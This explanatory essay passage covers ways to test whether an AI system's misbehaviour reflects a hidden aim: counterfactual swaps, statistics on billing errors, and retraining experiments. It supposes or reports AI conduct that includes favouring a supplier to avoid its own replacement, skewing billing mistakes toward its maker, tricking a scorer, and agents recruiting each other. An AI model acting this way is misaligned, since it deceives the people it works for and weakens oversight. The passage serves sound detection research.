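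Researchers can also change an action's consequences while keeping the task the same, as Lynch and colleagues did with the labels. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two equally good suppliers, one of which also sells an AI system that would replace the assistant. Researchers could swap which supplier sells that system and see whether the assistant's choice changes. An assistant that had only misread the prices would have no reason to change its choice.

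Real records could help too, because random errors should benefit each side about equally often. If 33 of an assistant's 40 billing mistakes favoured the company that made it, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. There could still be an innocent cause, such as a form that the model regularly misreads, so researchers would have to change the form and check whether the pattern persisted.

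None of these tests can show where an aim came from, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the data and training again to see what changes. If agents retrained without rewards for cooperation stopped recruiting one another but still tried to trick the scorer, the two behaviours would probably have separate causes. If both behaviours stopped, Cotra's idea of a single underlying aim would look more plausible.
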